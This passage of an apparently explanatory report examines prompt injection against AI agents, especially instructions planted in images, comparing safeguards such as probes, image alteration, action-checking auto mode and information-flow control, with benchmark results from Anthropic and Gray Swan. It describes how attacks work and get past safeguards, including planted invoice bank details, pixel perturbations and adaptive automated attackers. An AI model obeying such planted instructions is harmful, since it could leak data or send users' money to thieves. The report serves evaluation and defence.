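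Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier determined which model answered each request, so the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways. But the classifier, a safeguard against misuse by users, had evidently given outside attackers an easier target. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

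#### Altering the image

Software can resize, compress or otherwise alter an image before the model receives it. This can break a pixel perturbation, which depends on fine details, but legible words survive. JPEG compression removed most of the effect of Zhang and colleagues' doctored images, but not that of an adapted version.

Altering an image before the model reads it takes little computation, but it can blur the small print in a contract or the labels on a chart. Shrinking an image can even make hidden words readable. Anthropic's published tests cover only the probes and a check on the agent's actions, so they don't measure how much protection altering images would add.

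#### Limiting what the model may do

Limits on the model's actions reduce the damage if it follows a planted instruction, whereas the other safeguards try to stop it from following one. These limits do not close any of the three gaps in wording, enforcement and compliance, but they work whether the instruction came in text, in a picture or in a perturbation that nobody could have recognised.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that examines each action the model is about to take and blocks those that look dangerous. An attack has to get past both layers, which Anthropic describes as failing independently. By September 2026, auto mode was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

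How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether the two layers fail independently. If each misses 10% of attacks, a number invented for illustration, then 1% of attacks get past both when the failures are independent, and 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks. An instruction that looks like an ordinary part of the task, such as a supplier's "updated" bank details in a scanned invoice, might well get past both.

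Microsoft has developed a stricter approach called FIDES, which uses information-flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection "deterministically", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports. In information-flow control, software tracks which data came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules about what those data may influence, so nobody has to detect an attack. If the software labels a scanned invoice as untrusted, everything the model derives from the invoice is untrusted too, whatever the image contains.

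Fixed rules also block legitimate work. An agent under such a rule could not pay a genuine invoice on its own, because the account number comes from an untrusted document. A person can approve the payment, but people who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests. Approval also works only if the person can spot the problem. In the Ghostcommit demonstration, the developer approved code that contained the stolen credentials as a string of numbers.

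### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for agents that use a web browser. The attacks come from professional testers, and a program checks whether each attack succeeded. In the July and September tests, the attacker had ten attempts at each scenario.

| Model | Results published | Scenarios | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Success per attempt, with safeguards |
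|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 129 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 129 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 129 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | September 2026 | 110 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | September 2026 | 110 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 110 | 2.64% | 0% |

The May figures are from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, as VentureBeat reports them. All the figures are for models that reasoned before acting. In the July and September results, "safeguards" means auto mode.

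From May to July, the model became harder to manipulate. Without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. The safeguards apparently improved too, because the rate with safeguards fell from 0.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts, for the same Opus 4.8. The final drop, from one success to none, could easily be chance.

A company can't assume that a newer or more capable model, or one that reasons before acting, will resist attacks better. In the July test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, but in only 0.93% against the cheaper Sonnet 5. Reasoning before acting made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser (31.5% with reasoning, 17.8% without) but less vulnerable in coding (7.03% with reasoning, 17.44% without).

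In September, Gray Swan found that its earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had let the models reason. With the correct setting, the attack success rate for Opus 5 in graphical computer use was 3.57%, not the 0.39% that Anthropic had published in July. The error did not affect the browser results. Anthropic had also begun to include answers from fallback models since July, which may explain a little of the difference.

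#### What no successes in 129 scenarios means

No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which implies an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts. This bound assumes that the scenarios are independent and that they represent the situations in which people use the product.

The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But it also chose the websites and tasks, and attackers may find others where their attacks succeed more often. The bound does not cover an attacker with 200 attempts, attacks stronger than those tested, or a product without auto mode.

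The bound also doesn't apply to images specifically, because the agents encountered the attacks "via screenshots or page reads" and Anthropic does not say how many came by each route. If 30 of the 129 attacks had arrived in screenshots, the bound for screenshots would be 3/30, or 10%. If none had, the test would not have covered screenshots at all.

In the September test, one attack succeeded with auto mode on, against Fable 5, after another classifier had passed the session to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says all the successful attacks in this test were in low-severity scenarios. It developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones, so attackers who worked directly against the newer models might have done better.

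### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan runs the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which it built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. The benchmark uses attacks from public competitions, including the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Anthropic began reporting results on it after its models had reached nearly perfect scores on an older benchmark.

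The version in the July card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. An attacker had a 5.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against Opus 5. For a single attempt, the chances were 0.5% and 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the chance was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

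The gap between companies is probably real, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. However, Anthropic reported these comparisons itself, and they cover only harmful actions by agents.

By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On this version, the rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% for Opus 5, more than twice the July figure. The new attacks and scenarios are probably the main reason for the increase, although the September test also let older models answer some requests.

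Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%, the lowest of any model in the test. The breakdown is more relevant to images:

| Setting | Success against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Graphical computer use | 4.1% |
| Coding | 0.3% |
| Other tool use | 0.0% |

Most of the remaining successful attacks were against agents that work from screenshots. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports the same pattern for Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model from October 2026. This fits the idea that resistance to planted instructions carries over imperfectly from text to images. But agents that click through a graphical interface also have different tasks and tools, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of using images instead of text.

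Gray Swan's automated attacker produced the opposite result. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts in graphical computer use and 9.26% of attempts in coding. The coding successes were almost entirely due to the fallback to Opus 4.8. Graphical interfaces are therefore not always the weakest setting, and the ranking depends on the attacker and on which model answers.

### What a stronger attacker changed

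For the September card, Gray Swan also built a new version of its automated attacker for coding and trained it for longer and on more varied attacks. The attacker again had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

| Model | Success per attempt, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Success per attempt, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
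| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

In July, the old attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 of 40 scenarios. Less than six weeks later, the new attacker succeeded in most attempts and in every scenario.

The probes cut attackers' success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, yet they protected only two more scenarios out of 40. They would help considerably against an attacker who gets one chance, but they made almost no difference against one who can keep trying.

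Anthropic calls this a stress test, not a realistic threat. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with every attempt. The test also measured the probes without auto mode's check on actions, which might have blocked some of the attacks. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 went through the fallback to Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

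These are good reasons not to read 57% as the risk to an ordinary programmer. But the new attacker found weaknesses in almost every scenario, even though the models had looked nearly immune to the old one. The published tests of graphical computer use don't include a comparable new attacker, so the rates there may be low partly because the attack is outdated.

### Whether developers test images separately

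The July and September cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 divide results by activity (coding, tool use, computer use and browsing) rather than by medium, so neither gives a separate result for images. The closest results come from tests of graphical computer use, which cover planted instructions that an agent sees on a screen. Those tests don't show whether a chatbot would follow a sentence in an uploaded chart, or whether a pixel perturbation would work.

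Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, but that claim isn't specific to images. The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A buyer should look for a separate figure for images before relying on a low overall rate of successful attacks from either model's card, because the attacks tested may have been mostly text.

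OpenAI and Google have disclosed less than Anthropic in the cards that journalists have compared. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has a single section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and outside services. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reports a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers can't compare it directly with an attack success rate. Testing known attacks also shows little about how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

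OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but didn't show success rates for each route of attack or for repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over previous models but gave no absolute rates, as VentureBeat reported. Outsiders can't work out from either card how often an instruction in an image succeeds. Both companies have since released newer models, and these descriptions may not apply to them.

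A company that discloses less may be just as secure, because it may run tests that it doesn't publish. Customers can find out only by testing the product or asking the company for its results.

### Is prompt injection nearly solved?

In a July 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said it was very hard to attack successfully. The Decoder wrote that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers.

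Within two months, Anthropic's published success rate for attacks in the browser fell from 31.5% to 3.70% without safeguards, and from 0.5% to zero with them. Gray Swan's tests also showed the improvement, so it doesn't depend only on Anthropic's own scenarios. Auto mode checks actions as well as content, so it can stop an attack even if the probes miss the instruction.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. There is a theoretical argument for this, since Pant and colleagues showed that no detector can perfectly separate trusted from untrusted input if the two overlap inside the model. A sentence such as "use the new account number" can be legitimate in one document and malicious in another.

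That argument doesn't establish how large the remaining error is, and most users would accept an error rate of one in a billion. It also doesn't apply to fixed limits on actions, which work without detecting anything. If a system requires a person's approval to send money, the agent can't send it to a thief on its own, even if its model follows every planted instruction.

The stronger evidence that the problem is not nearly solved is that Opus 5 looked very robust in July, but by September a better attacker had beaten it in all 40 coding scenarios. PYMNTS similarly described an earlier attack success rate of 1% as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

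Even low attack success rates matter because attackers can work at scale. Anthropic notes that one planted instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. An attacker can also subscribe to a public product, test many versions privately, and publish only one that works. The average success rate across all attempts is then a poor guide to the risk from the page users encounter. Such an attack isn't easy, because the provider might notice the private trials and a later update might stop it from working.

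Much of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. Anthropic's current browser agents with auto mode come close if it means that known kinds of attack rarely cause harmful actions. The coding results contradict the stronger claim that a determined attacker with time to adapt will fail. There is no comparable evidence on slanted answers, because the tests count actions that a program can recognise, such as sending a file. They would not count a summary that is slightly too favourable to a supplier as a successful attack.

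### Cheaper, older and open-weight models

Many people use models that are less resistant than those at the top of the benchmark. On the September version, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. An attacker who doesn't care which assistant the victim uses has many easier targets than Fable 5.1.

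Cheaper models are attractive for sorting invoices and reading large numbers of documents, jobs that involve many images and little human attention. In the July results, attacks on the most capable version of GPT-5.6 succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, the other two versions. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers, but Pogorelec reports that it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. However, Sonnet 5 resisted better than more expensive models in several tests.

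Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. A company that does so has no probes or checks on actions like a provider's unless it adds its own. An attacker can download the same model and, like Schlarmann and Hein, use it to compute perturbations, which is much harder to do against a model whose internals are secret.

There are few results for open models in current agents, especially for images. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was in the September comparison, but Gray Swan did not test it on graphical computer use. In the earlier competition, Qwen3 VL, an open model that accepts images, was among the weakest. One advantage of an open model is that its operator fully controls the surrounding system. A model that reads invoices on a computer with no internet connection can't email them to anyone, though it can still misreport their contents.

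Old models stay in use for years because companies build software around them and are reluctant to change it. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. A customer who pays for the newest model may also sometimes get an answer from an older one, as when Fable 5.1 falls back to Opus 4.8. Companies therefore need to find out which models can answer requests in their products and test each one with images.
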